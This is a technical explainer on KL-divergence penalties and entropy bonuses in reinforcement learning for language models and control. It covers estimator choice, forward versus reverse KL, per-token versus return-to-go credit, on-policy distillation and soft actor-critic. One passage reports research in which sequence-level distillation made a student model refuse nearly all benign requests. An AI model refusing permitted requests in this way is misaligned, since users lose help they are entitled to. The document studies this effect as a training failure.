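Tang and Munos also measured the distance between the k3 runs and the forward-KL optimum, which kept falling as they used more samples. So k3 in the loss does converge, but to the policy that maximizes reward minus forward KL. This is good evidence for the derivation, though it comes from a problem where the policy can represent any distribution and training runs to convergence.

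### Why the difference is often invisible

Write the policy as π = π_ref(1 + ε), where ε is each response's relative change. Expanding the logarithms gives, with averages taken under the reference,

KL(π‖π_ref) ≈ ½ E[ε²] − ⅙ E[ε³]

KL(π_ref‖π) ≈ ½ E[ε²] − ⅓ E[ε³]

Reverse and forward KL have the same leading term and differ only at third order. If the correct answer's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.12, reverse KL is 0.0021 and forward KL is 0.0020. If it rises from 0.10 to 0.5, they are 0.51 and 0.37.

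When differences in reward are small compared with β, both formulas reduce to π_ref(1 + (r − r̄)/β), where r̄ is the reference policy's average reward, so the two optima nearly agree. The top row of the table shows almost no gap because a strong penalty keeps the policy close to π_ref, where the direction of the KL hardly matters.

When the penalty is weak, a short training run can have the same effect. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on math problems, k3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave similar rewards at any given distance from the reference. They suggest that the model had not moved far enough for the two divergences to differ. They used β = 0.001. With rewards of 0 and 1, both optima would then be wrong at most 0.1 percent of the time on any question the reference sometimes gets right. The runs probably stopped well short of either optimum, so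 the similar curves are weak evidence of where much longer training would end.

### Does forward KL keep the policy more diverse?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the textbook description of reverse and forward KL doesn't carry over to these penalties. Machine-learning textbooks describe reverse KL as mode-seeking, meaning that it settles on one peak of a distribution, and forward KL as mass-covering, meaning that it spreads over all of them. If that description did apply here, k3 in the loss might preserve varied answers by accident.

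The intuition that reverse KL seeks a single peak while forward KL covers them all can mislead here for two reasons. First, it comes from fitting a simple shape, such as a single bell curve, to a target with several peaks, whereas a flexible model can match all the peaks with either divergence. Second, the penalty measures distance from the reference, but diversity depends on the policy that reward and penalty jointly favor. For reverse KL, the identity above shows that training amounts to minimizing reverse KL to π*. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, outside trivial cases, the objective with a forward-KL penalty is not equivalent to minimizing forward KL to any fixed target.

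For any two responses, the normalizing constant cancels out of the reverse-KL optimum:

log(π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β

When two responses have equal probability under the reference policy, a small difference in reward can make one far more likely than the other under the optimal policy. With reverse KL and β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one response about 10^43 times as likely as the other. With forward KL at the same β, the ratio is 200 to 1 if these are the only two responses. The weaker response still gets only half a percent of the probability, so neither optimum is diverse in practice.

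If two responses have equal rewards, the optimal policies under forward and reverse KL both keep them in the same proportions as the reference, whatever β is. Lowering β therefore never raises the probability of a rare correct answer relative to a common one with the same reward. This case covers most training on math, where every correct answer gets a reward of 1. There, the direction of the KL affects only how much probability wrong answers keep, and forward KL mostly preserves wrong answers at the optimum. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* found that reverse KL worked better than forward KL for training a small Qwen3 model, and suggests that forward KL kept more randomness than is useful for math reasoning.

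When two responses differ in both reward and reference probability, β determines which one the optimal policy favors. GX-Chen and colleagues built an example with a common response (reward 0.75, reference log-probability −4.05) and a rarer one (reward 1, reference log-probability −5.95). By the formula, the preference should flip at β = 0.25/1.90 ≈ 0.13. In their simulation, the reverse-KL policy favored the common response at β = 0.15 and the rarer one at β = 0.10.

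They also asked a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to pick 1 or 2 at random and rewarded either answer equally. Across several values of β, all but one of the runs with an ordinary penalty ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the original model already preferred. The optimal policy keeps the original model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so unless that model hardly ever chose 2, some of the collapse must have come from training rather than the objective. Chance imbalances between batches are a likely cause, since a weak penalty corrects them slowly.

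A designer who wants variety among good answers has to change the target. GX-Chen and colleagues do this by raising the reward of every response above a quality threshold. They pick one good response z as an anchor and give every other good response y the reward

r(z) + β(log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

With k1 in the reward, the penalty's own β log π_ref(y) cancels the last term, so the optimum gives all good answers equal probability, however likely each is under the reference. Using an entropy bonus with weight η alongside the reverse-KL penalty has a milder effect. It changes the optimum to π_ref^(β/(β+η)) · exp(r/(β+η)), up to normalization. With η = β, a correct answer that is 100 times rarer than another under the reference is only 10 times rarer under the optimum.

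The modified reward worked with both directions of KL. On open-ended chat prompts, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave 3.96 distinct kinds of answer in ten attempts after GRPO, 4.14 with the modified reward and reverse KL, and 4.62 with forward KL. The standard errors are about 0.25, so the evidence that forward KL does better is only suggestive.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) take a different view. They observe that reinforcement learning often improves a model's first attempt while making it less likely that any of several attempts succeeds, and they see other divergences as an overlooked remedy. The two positions are compatible if the benefit of these divergences arises during training. Forward KL strongly penalizes the policy when a response's probability gets close to zero, so it could stop chance from eliminating a correct answer that both optima would keep.

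## Which tokens are charged for drift from the reference?

Each token a language model generates becomes part of the context for all later tokens in the response. The exact reverse-KL gradient therefore charges a token for its own drift from the reference and for all the drift that follows it. A penalty computed token by token in the loss charges each token only for its own drift, even when the samples are on-policy and the estimator is correct for every token.

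### The gradient for a sequence

Let c_t be the context of token t, meaning the prompt and all the tokens before it. Write d_t for the token's log-ratio, log(π(y_t|c_t)/π_ref(y_t|c_t)), and g_t for ∇log π(y_t|c_t). A response's probability is a product of token probabilities, so its log-ratio is the sum of the d_t and its ∇log π is the sum of the g_t. The reverse-KL gradient for a whole response, E[log(π/π_ref) ∇log π], becomes

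∇KL(π‖π_ref) = E[(Σ_s d_s)(Σ_t g_t)]

Many of these products average to zero. If token s comes before token t, then d_s is a constant by the time the policy chooses token t, and g_t averages to zero over the possible next tokens. This leaves

∇KL(π‖π_ref) = E[Σ_t (d_t + d_{t+1} + … + d_T) g_t]

Each token's coefficient is the return-to-go of the log-ratios, meaning their sum from that token to the end of the response. Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) used this form in *MiniLLM* to train small language models to imitate large ones. Giving every token the sum for the whole response is also correct on average, but *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* points out that dropping the earlier log-ratios removes almost half of the terms, which reduces the noise.

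Suppose the hotel model writes "The hotel dazzles", and the log-ratios for the three words are 0.1, 0 and 2.0. The policy is about as likely as the reference to write the first two words, but e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to write "dazzles".

| Token | Local coefficient | Return-to-go | Whole-response sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| hotel | 0 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| dazzles | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

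With local coefficients, the penalty discourages "dazzles" but not "hotel". With return-to-go, it discourages both equally, because "hotel" led to the context in which the policy drifted.

One sample can't show whether "hotel" caused the later drift, but the average over many samples can. Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, write the average coefficient for a candidate token as its own log-ratio, plus the divergence expected after it, minus the divergence expected before choosing it. If the policy would gush just as much after "The room" as after "The hotel", the future terms are the same for both words. On average, then, a token is penalized for later drift only to the extent that it leads to more drift than the alternatives.

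### What a per-token loss leaves out

The sequence-level KL is the expected sum of the next-token KLs at the contexts that the policy visits. Changing the parameters changes the next-token KLs, and it also changes how often each context arises. A loss-side penalty differentiates the KLs and treats the contexts as given. The missing part of the gradient, as Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, write it, is

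E[Σ_t (d_{t+1} + … + d_T) g_t]

This is the same product-rule omission that gives k1 and k3 the wrong gradient in the loss, but here it occurs between tokens. Using a better estimator or computing each next-token KL exactly doesn't fix it.

The equivalence between k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss therefore holds only if k2 is half the square of the whole response's log-ratio. In the example, the derivative of (0.1 + 0 + 2.0)²/2 gives every token the coefficient 2.1, as in the last column of the table. Summing half the square of each token's log-ratio instead gives the tokens coefficients of 0.1, 0 and 2.0. This per-token loss lacks the cross terms, such as 0.1 × 2.0, through which one token's log-ratio affects another token's coefficient.

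k3 in the loss has a further problem when the trainer applies it token by token. Its average gradient is that of forward KL at each context, but the contexts come from the policy. The forward KL between whole responses averages over contexts that the reference would produce. Tang and Munos conclude that per-token k3 doesn't supply even part of the gradient of any sequence-level divergence.

A per-token reverse-KL penalty supplies part of a gradient, but that part need not be the gradient of any function. Suppose a model writes A with probability p(a), where a is a parameter, and otherwise stops. After A it writes one more token, whose divergence from the reference is K(b). The local update for b is p(a)K′(b), since the model reaches that token with probability p(a). The local update for a depends only on a. If the two updates were the gradient of some function, the derivative of a's update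 with respect to b would equal the derivative of b's update with respect to a. But the derivative of a's update is zero and that of b's is p′(a)K′(b), so they agree only where K′(b) = 0, which is where the later token already matches the reference. Adding the missing term, p′(a)K(b), to a's update makes them agree everywhere. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) calls the local version "only a semi-gradient" for this reason.

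With no reward, a flexible enough policy still ends up at the reference under local updates, because it can match the reference in every context. With a reward, the two updates generally lead to different policies. Suppose a model can solve a math problem by algebra or by geometry, and the reference picks each half the time. The reference answers correctly half the time after choosing algebra and one time in a hundred after choosing geometry. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, and β is 0.1.

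Training raises the chance of a right answer to more than 99.5 percent with either method, but geometry requires far more drift, about 4.6 nats against 0.7 for algebra. The exact gradient counts that drift in the penalty on the choice of method, so the optimal policy picks algebra 98 percent of the time. The local update leaves it out and so treats the two methods as nearly equal, and the resulting policy picks algebra 51 percent of the time. That policy's total KL from the reference is 2.6 nats, against 1.4 for the optimal policy, and it is slightly less accurate.

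*Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) finds the same structure when one model learns from several teachers at once. The sequence-level optimum weights each token by a geometric mean of the teachers' probabilities, multiplied by a value that sums over all possible continuations. Normalizing the geometric mean separately at each token leaves out that value and gives a different policy.

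### How PPO passes a penalty back

Let V(c_t) be the return-to-go that PPO's value network, or critic, predicts from context c_t. Let r_t be the token's reward, which is −βd_t plus, at the last token, the response's score, and let γ be a discount on later rewards. The prediction error at token t is

δ_t = r_t + γV(c_{t+1}) − V(c_t)

Generalized advantage estimation combines these errors into an advantage, using a second factor λ between 0 and 1:

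A_t = δ_t + γλ δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …

For the hotel sentence with β = 1, γ = 1 and no score, suppose the critic predicts a remaining return of −0.6 at the start, −0.8 after "The" and −1.5 after "The hotel". The three prediction errors are then −0.3, −0.7 and −0.5.

| Token | λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | −0.3 | −1.42 | −1.5 |
| hotel | −0.7 | −1.18 | −1.2 |
| dazzles | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

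At λ = 0, "hotel" has the most negative advantage, although its own log-ratio is zero, because it moved the text from a context with an expected penalty of 0.8 to one with an expected penalty of 1.5. Later drift affects the advantage at this setting only through the critic's predictions. If the critic always predicted zero, each token's advantage would reflect only its own penalty. At λ = 1, the advantage is the actual return-to-go minus the prediction, so a bad critic adds noise but no bias. At λ = 0.95, a common setting, a prediction error 20 tokens later is weighted at 36 percent and one 100 tokens later at 0.6 percent. Over longer distances, PPO depends on the critic to attribute penalties to earlier tokens.

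Discounting shrinks distant penalties however good the critic is. With γ = 0.99, drift 100 tokens later counts for 37 percent and drift 1,000 tokens later for 0.004 percent. With γ = 0, the reward-side penalty applies to each token only for its own drift and gives the same update as per-token k2 in the loss. So putting the penalty in the reward doesn't guarantee that earlier tokens are penalized for later drift. A loss term can also penalize them for it by multiplying each log-probability by the return-to-go, held constant with a stop-gradient. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* restores the future term to GRPO in much the same way.

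A return-to-go penalty also affects response length. The expected divergence of each further token is never negative, so a policy can lower its penalty by stopping early. Gu and colleagues found that this made their models output empty responses, so they replaced the sum of future log-ratios with an average. A local penalty doesn't count later drift against the decision to continue.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, divide the output of a model that checks its own work into solution attempts, which can run to hundreds of tokens, and short decisions to stop or try again. They argue that a KL penalty in the reward constrains how the model writes solutions much more than how it decides, because an attempt's penalty grows with its length and a decision's doesn't. This is true of the penalty each action incurs directly, but their formula for an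 action's value also includes the discounted value of what comes next, so a decision to try again is also penalized for drift in the next attempt.

### Tests in distillation

On-policy distillation is useful for comparing the two kinds of credit because the divergence is often the whole objective, so no other reward can mask a defect in the KL gradient. A student model generates responses, and a teacher model serves as the reference. The main difference from ordinary regularization is that the student starts far from the teacher, whereas a policy in RLHF usually starts equal to its reference.

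Tang and Munos distilled a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model into an 8-billion-parameter one, using 7,500 math prompts and four samples per gradient estimate. Per-token k3 hardly reduced the sequence-level KL. The correct per-token gradient did reduce it, and the sequence-level gradient reduced it faster. Subtracting the average of the other samples and using return-to-go instead of the whole-response sum each cut noise and improved the sequence-level gradient further. The experiment shows that the future term helps reduce the sequence-level KL, the objective it belongs to, and that its noise is manageable with only four samples. Tang and Munos did not measure whether the student solved more problems.

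Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *β-OPSD*, did measure problem solving. Their teacher is the same model as the student but can also read the reference solution. To keep the target within reach, they averaged the logits of student and teacher. With this target held the same, they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with each kind of credit and averaged its accuracy over 12 attempts per problem:

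| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.00 | 37.22 | 14.44 |
| Local credit | 49.44 | 32.78 | 13.06 |
| Return-to-go | 50.56 | 38.33 | 16.67 |

Return-to-go scored higher than local credit by 1.12, 5.55 and 3.61 points. Local credit left the model worse than before training on all three competitions. Each competition has 30 problems, so the gains amount to between 4 and 20 more correct answers in 360 attempts. Xu and colleagues used a discount of 0.99 by default, so the result favors looking ahead about a hundred tokens rather than the exact gradient. Even with return-to-go, the model did no better than before training when the target was the teacher itself, scoring 47.30, 35.53 and 14.44.

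The largest reported gains come from *GR-OPD* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which gives every token in a response the same credit, a weighted average of the differences between the teacher's and the student's log-probabilities. It normalizes this average within a group of responses, as GRPO does with rewards. Across five pairings of Qwen3 models, the average score on six math benchmarks was 4.5 to 21 points higher than with local credit. In one pairing, it was 45.1 instead of 34.1. In two others, where a teacher that reasons at length trained a student that doesn't, training collapsed with local credit but not with GR-OPD.

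However, this comparison changes several things at once. Local credit had no group baseline or normalization. The weights also fall by 1 percent with each token from the start of the response, so the first 300 tokens supply about 95 percent of the score for responses of up to 28,672 tokens. For a later token, the score is nearly all feedback on text the student had already written, and such feedback contributes nothing to the exact gradient on average. The method therefore differs considerably from return-to-go. Its success suggests that early feedback, compared across responses, is a good training signal, but provides little evidence about whether later drift should count.

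Wang and colleagues' ablations strengthen that doubt. When they trained on the weighted average without the group comparison, accuracy in all five pairings rose briefly and then fell as responses grew toward the length limit. Weighting all tokens equally also destabilized training, even with the group comparison. They suggest that the student can raise its average by adding repetitive text on which the teacher's predictions match its own.

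### The case for local credit

The usual argument for leaving out the future term is that it adds noise. A token near the start of a 10,000-token response has a coefficient made of 10,000 log-ratios, most of which have little to do with that token. Fu and colleagues assume that every log-ratio and every token's gradient has a limited size, and derive a bound on the variance that grows like T² with local credit and T⁴ with sequence-level credit, where T is the number of tokens in the response.

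These worst-case bounds apply when all the terms point in the same direction. If the terms at different tokens were independent and averaged to zero, the variances would grow like T and T². The gap would still widen with length, but for a response of 10,000 tokens, the larger variance would be 10,000 times the smaller rather than 100 million times.

Fu and colleagues also tested discounts (γ) between 0 and 1 on a toy problem, in which a small student network learns from two teachers to move a point along a line toward a target. The student consistently moved toward the targets with γ = 0, but often settled in the wrong place with γ = 1. In several runs with γ at 0.75 or 1, the gradient's variance stayed at least ten times higher than with smaller discounts. The estimator had no baseline; adding one helped in the Llama experiment.

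On language models, they kept credit local and improved the signal at each token by comparing student and teacher on the teacher's 32 most probable tokens, instead of only the sampled token. This raised the average score on five math benchmarks from 36.4 to 41.7. They didn't try sequence-level credit there, but the result shows that some of the weakness of ordinary local credit comes from relying on a single sampled token. Gu and colleagues had combined the two ideas earlier, by computing each token's own term exactly over the vocabulary and sampling only the future term.

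*On-Policy Distillation* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) sets the discount to zero. It calls higher discounts "more mathematically correct" but reports, without giving figures, that they did not improve performance. With local credit, its 8-billion-parameter student went from 60 to 70 percent on AIME 2024 in about 150 steps. Local credit also lets the trainer score a response before it is finished and learn from partial responses.

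One of the company's examples suggests why the future term may add little. The student is asked how many ice cubes remain in a frying pan and treats the question as pure arithmetic. The teacher gives low probability to the tokens that begin the wrong line of reasoning, but not to the wrong final answer, which is predictable from the text before it. A good teacher's next-token probabilities already reflect where the reasoning so far is likely to lead. In such cases most of the divergence occurs at the mistake, so local credit penalizes the right tokens.

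Later log-ratios may also be poor feedback. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists this as a risk separate from variance. Fu and colleagues show a student stuck in a loop while the teacher assigns high probability to each repetition, since repetition is the most likely continuation of repetitive text. The log-ratios in the loop are small, so return-to-go gives the tokens that led into it only a small penalty.

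For reinforcement learning with a separate reward, *EMA Policy Gradient* recommends a token-level penalty in the loss. It reports that sequence-level KL does not help with reasoning and tool use, where responses are long and rewards are reliable. This fits the noise argument, because a noisy penalty adds less and can do more harm when the reward already identifies good responses.

### When future agreement misleads

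Strauss and colleagues show that the exact gradient can push the student in the wrong direction for a long time, even when the trainer computes it without sampling error. They call the cause a future agreement bias, meaning that the gradient favors tokens after which the student and teacher currently agree, however unlikely the teacher is to choose those tokens.

Their example is a path through a binary tree, where each step goes to A or B and only the path with A at every step is correct. The teacher picks A at the first step with probability 0.9999. After that, it keeps picking A with the same probability if the first step was A, but picks at random if the first step was B. The student initially picks at random at every step.

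With 15 steps, the first step's log-ratio is −0.7 for A and 8.5 for B, so local credit pushes the student toward A. But after A, the student disagrees with the teacher at each of the next 14 steps, by 3.9 nats on average, while after B they agree perfectly. The expected sum of log-ratios over all 15 steps is about 54 for A and 8.5 for B, so the exact gradient pushes the student toward B.

Under both updates, the optimal policy is to copy the teacher. Strauss and colleagues prove that, for a teacher that becomes more certain as the tree gets deeper, sequence-level training needs a number of steps that grows exponentially in the square of the depth, while local training needs only slightly more than a linear number. When they trained a transformer on the task with sequence-level credit, it first put almost all the probability on B and corrected this only after it had matched the teacher at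 the later steps.

They then looked for the same effect in safety training. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student learned from an 8-billion-parameter teacher on 6,000 prompts, half of them harmful. The teacher refused 17.5 percent of the benign requests. With sequence-level credit, the student came to refuse nearly all of them, while local credit moved its refusal rates toward the teacher's. Refusals are short and formulaic, so the student and teacher assign similar probabilities to the remaining tokens once a refusal has begun. Over-refusal also appeared with a pair of Gemma 3 models.

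The bias can help when the text both models agree on is correct. If a problem has several solutions and the student can already finish one of them, sequence-level credit quickly makes that solution more likely. Local credit keeps pulling the student toward the teacher's most likely solution, which may be harder to learn. Strauss and colleagues showed this on a modified tree and on arithmetic problems.

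In ordinary RLHF, the bias is absent at first because the policy equals the reference, so no context leads to divergence. It can appear later if training changes some kinds of response more than others. Suppose the policy has drifted a long way in its helpful answers and hardly at all in its refusals. Unlike a local penalty, a return-to-go penalty then penalizes the opening words of a refusal less than those of an answer. This effect may persist with more training, unlike in distillation. The later drift does lower the penalized objective, as it did for the geometry solution, and the optimal policy includes it only if the reward is large enough.

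## Does a local entropy bonus solve the maximum-entropy problem?

A local entropy bonus generally doesn't solve the maximum-entropy problem, because it counts only the current state's entropy and ignores entropy later in the episode. The two objectives give the same policy only when actions don't affect how much entropy comes later. The same distinction between local and return-to-go credit applies to penalties for drift from a reference. Control researchers studied it before it became pressing for language models, and they also worked out when training converges.

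### Soft values and the Boltzmann policy

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning maximizes reward plus entropy over the whole episode:

E[Σ_t γ^t (r_t + τ H(π(·|s_t)))]

Here s_t is the state at step t (for a language model, the text so far), γ is the discount, and the temperature τ plays the role of β. In *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, Schulman and colleagues define two value functions for this objective, using a KL penalty to any reference policy. With plain entropy they are:

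Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = E[Q(s, a)] + τ H(π(·|s))

The soft Q-function is the value of taking action a in state s, including the policy's entropy at every later state s′. It leaves out the policy's entropy at s, which is the same whichever action the policy samples. The soft value function V includes that entropy.

To find the best policy, start from the last decision in an episode. Its Q-values are just rewards, so it is the single-decision problem with a uniform reference, and the solution is a softmax of Q/τ. Substituting this softmax into the formula for V gives

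V*(s) = τ log Σ_a exp(Q*(s, a)/τ)

This is the highest soft value the state can have. It goes into the Q-values of the decision before, and the same step repeats back to the start. The optimal policy at every state is therefore

π*(a|s) = exp((Q*(s, a) − V*(s))/τ)

which Schulman and colleagues call the Boltzmann policy.

Suppose a robot has to leave a building. From the hall, it can take a door straight outside or enter a corridor that ends in two more doors. Every way out earns a reward of 1, and there is no discount. The corridor's two doors are equally good, so the policy picks each half the time and the corridor's soft value is 1 + τ log 2. In the hall, the softmax gives the door a weight of exp(1/τ) and the corridor a weight of exp(1/τ + log 2), twice as large. The robot therefore enters the corridor with probability 2/3 at any temperature τ, and uses each of the three exits a third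 of the time.

### What the local bonus leaves out

A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) trains one policy on many parallel copies of a task, and A2C is its synchronous version. O'Donoghue, Munos and colleagues (2016), in *Combining policy gradient and Q-learning*, write the usual update for such methods as

E[Q^π(s, a) ∇log π(a|s)] + τ E[∇H(π(·|s))]

Q^π is the ordinary Q-function, the expected future reward without entropy. The second term, like a per-token KL loss, treats the states in the batch as fixed. The original PPO objective includes the same kind of entropy term.

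The exact gradient has a further term, which gives each action credit for the entropy that follows it:

τ E[Σ_t (γH_{t+1} + γ²H_{t+2} + …) ∇log π(a_t|s_t)]

Schulman and colleagues compare the penalty to a cost for "mental effort", of which the local update counts only the immediate part.

A trainer can include future entropy by adding −τ log π(a|s) to the reward for each sampled action. Because E[−log π ∇log π] = ∇H, this term also covers the current state's entropy, and keeping the separate bonus would count that entropy twice. If the trainer instead adds the exact entropy H(π(·|s)) to each reward, the current state's term is the same for every action and drops out of the average gradient, so the separate bonus is still needed.

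O'Donoghue and colleagues derive the policy at which the local update stops, assuming that it has a separate parameter for every state and action. At that point Q^π(s, a) − τ log π(a|s) must be equal for all actions in a state. Averaging over the policy shows that the common value is V^π(s) + τH(π(·|s)), where V^π is the ordinary value, so

π(a|s) = exp((Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s))/τ − H(π(·|s)))

This too is a softmax, but over the ordinary Q-function. In the building, both actions in the hall have an ordinary Q-value of 1, so the robot enters the corridor with probability 1/2 and uses the three exits with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. If p is the probability of entering the corridor, the exact gradient with respect to its log-odds is

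τ p(1 − p)(log((1 − p)/p) + log 2)

The local update lacks the final log 2 term. At p = 1/2 it is zero, while the exact gradient is 0.17τ and still pushes the policy toward the corridor.

Because the rewards are tied here, the two policies don't converge to each other as the temperature τ falls, but both become nearly optimal in ordinary reward. O'Donoghue and colleagues prove that with N actions, one step of lookahead can improve the Q-values at the local fixed point by at most Nτ/e, which goes to zero with τ. For the full objective, *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin, 2019) bounds the total loss of discounted reward by τ log N/(1 − γ).

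### The price of future entropy

Now replace the corridor's two exits with one exit and nine dead ends, which end the episode with a reward of 0. With τ = 0.5, a robot in the corridor finds the exit 45 percent of the time, whichever objective it follows. The objectives differ in how often they send it there:

| Objective | Enters the corridor | Gets out |
|---|---|---|
| Local bonus | 25% | 86% |
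| Future entropy | 69% | 62% |
| Future KL to a uniform policy | 18% | 90% |

The local bonus makes the robot act randomly in the corridor. The ordinary Q-function includes the reward lost this way but not the entropy gained. The full objective includes both, and it values the corridor at 1.40, more than the door's 1, because ten options allow a lot of entropy even if nine are worthless. A designer who wants entropy only to keep the policy from settling too early may not want the robot to seek out such places.

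In the last row, a penalty on KL to a uniform policy differs from an entropy bonus by a constant, which is log 10 in the corridor and doesn't apply to a robot that takes the door. With the original two-exit corridor, the KL version gives 1/2, the same as the local bonus, so the 2/3 result depends on rewarding entropy rather than penalizing KL. In a local loss, the constant makes no difference because its derivative is zero. Schulman and colleagues found that it made a large difference in soft Q-learning on Atari games, where a positive constant in the reward encourages longer episodes.

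### How soft actor-critic uses entropy twice

*Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) introduced SAC, an algorithm that learns from stored experience and solves the full problem by alternating between two networks. The critic estimates the soft Q-function, and the actor is the policy. In simplified form:

```
# Critic: entropy of the next state, in the value target
a2       = policy.sample(s2)
target   = r + gamma * (Q_old(s2, a2) - tau * policy.logprob(s2, a2))
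loss_Q   = (Q(s, a) - stop_gradient(target))**2

# Actor: entropy of the current state, in the policy update
a1       = policy.sample(s)       # gradients flow through the sample
loss_pi  = tau * policy.logprob(s, a1) - Q(s, a1)
```

The critic's target adds −τ log π for the next action, which on average is τ times the policy's entropy at the next state. Q_old, a delayed copy of the critic, already includes the expected entropy bonuses from later states. Up to a constant, the actor's loss is τ times the KL divergence from the policy to the softmax of Q/τ, so minimizing it moves the policy toward that softmax, which is the Boltzmann policy for the current critic.

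In the two-exit building with τ = 0.1, the critic learns a value of 1 for the door and 1.069 for the corridor. The actor divides the difference by 0.1, and the corridor becomes twice as likely as the door. If the engineer deletes the log-probability from the critic's target, both values become 1 and the actor chooses each with probability 1/2. SAC then has the same fixed point as the local bonus.

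If the entropy is instead deleted from the actor's loss, and there is a finite set of actions with no ties, the actor picks the single best action in every state. This policy has zero entropy, so the entropy term in the critic's target vanishes and the solution is the ordinary reward-maximizing policy. The entropy in the actor's loss keeps the policy random, and the entropy in the critic's target makes the policy favor actions that lead to more randomness later.

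### Does training settle on one policy?

The full objective has a single solution. Geist and colleagues show this with a regularized Bellman operator, which updates a guess at the value of every state by choosing the best policy one step ahead, net of a penalty such as negative entropy. If two guesses differ by at most d, the updated guesses differ by at most γd. Repeated updates therefore converge to the same values from any starting guess, with the error halving about every 69 rounds when γ = 0.99. The optimal policy is also unique because the penalty is strongly convex.

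*Soft Actor-Critic* proves that its two steps, when computed exactly, converge to the best policy in the class it searches. *Mirror descent actor-critic methods for entropy regularised MDPs in general spaces* (Zorba, Šiška and Szpruch, 2026) proves that a related method converges in general state and action spaces, with a critic that is inexact because it learns from experience. Earlier theory covered problems small enough to list every state and action in a table.

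The local bonus has no such guarantee, because it combines a softmax policy with ordinary values. Even a problem with one state can have two stable solutions. Suppose a robot earns 0.1 for each step it works and nothing when it switches itself off, which ends the episode. With γ = 0.99, working forever is worth 10. If p is the probability of working, the ordinary Q-value of working exceeds that of switching off by 0.1/(1 − 0.99p), so the local fixed points at τ = 1 satisfy

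log(p/(1 − p)) = 0.1/(1 − 0.99p)

This equation has three solutions, at p ≈ 0.555, 0.987 and 0.99995. Updates move p away from the middle solution and toward the other two. A policy that starts at even odds settles at 0.555, switches off almost at once and earns 0.12 on average. One that starts above 0.987 learns to switch off only about once in 21,000 steps. The first policy is stuck because working has little value for a robot that will probably switch off soon. One step of lookahead improves its values by only about 0.1, but its total loss is 9.9.

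The full objective has only the solution near 1, because the entropy of future steps also rewards the robot for staying on. Lowering the temperature τ below about 0.35 also removes the bad solution. Schulman and colleagues used τ = 0.01 on Atari, so this kind of trap may matter less at the settings engineers normally choose.

Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017), in *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, give a general reason to worry about the local bonus. They describe a policy by the share of time it spends on each state-action pair. The average reward is linear in these shares, and they prove that the average entropy of the action choices is concave in them. The full problem is therefore a convex program, in which every local optimum is global. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives the corresponding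 formulation for discounted rewards.

A3C instead weights each state's entropy by how often the previous policy visited that state. Neu and colleagues point out that this destroys the convexity, so training can stop at a bad local optimum. The weights also change after every update, so training may not converge. They write that they "believe the algorithm does not converge" but don't prove it, and *Lagrangian Duality in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes it as a conjecture. The working robot has the first problem but not the second, since its updates converge.

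Using the previous policy's visits isn't harmful in itself. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), PPO's predecessor, does the same but penalizes KL from the previous policy instead of rewarding entropy. With exact calculations and η as the step size, the two updates are

TRPO: π_new ∝ π_old · exp(η A)

A3C: π_new ∝ exp(η A)

where A is the ordinary advantage under the old policy. TRPO multiplies each new factor into the old policy, so its policy reflects the advantages from every round, while the A3C policy reflects only the latest ones. Neu and colleagues show that the exact TRPO update is identical to an older algorithm with a proof of convergence to the optimal policy.

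For A3C, the paper recommends following the gradient of the full objective, which uses an advantage that includes future entropy, and lowering the temperature over time. This method provably converges, but it scored about the same as the local version in the paper's grid world, so the local version's theoretical weakness did no visible harm there.

### Penalizing change between successive policies

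Omitting a penalty from the value target matters much less when the penalty is for departing from the previous policy. Geist and colleagues analyze two versions of this penalty. One includes the divergence in both the policy update and the value target, as in dynamic policy programming, and the other includes it only in the policy update, as in TRPO. With exact calculations, both approach the ordinary optimum, and the bound on their average loss over K rounds shrinks like 1/K. The penalty vanishes when the policy stops changing, but an entropy bonus with a fixed temperature doesn't, so the bonus's placement changes the solution.

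A penalty of this kind can also be hidden in the reward. *Munchausen Reinforcement Learning* (Vieillard, Pietquin and Geist, 2020) starts from soft Q-learning and adds ατ log π(a|s) to the reward, with α between 0 and 1. Maximum-entropy methods subtract log π, so adding it appears to reward predictability. The method is named after Baron Munchausen, who pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair, because it uses the policy's current preferences as evidence about which actions are good.

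To see what the added term does, take α = 1. Let q_k be the learned values after round k, π_k the policy whose log-probability went into them, and q′_k = q_k − τ log π_k the same values without that term. The next policy is the softmax of q_k/τ, which maximizes

E_π[q_k] + τH(π) = E_π[q′_k + τ log π_k − τ log π] = E_π[q′_k] − τ KL(π‖π_k)

So the entropy bonus and the added log-probability combine into a KL penalty toward the previous policy. The same substitution also produces this penalty in the value target. Vieillard and colleagues prove that, for smaller α, the method applies a KL penalty with weight ατ and an entropy bonus with weight (1 − α)τ.

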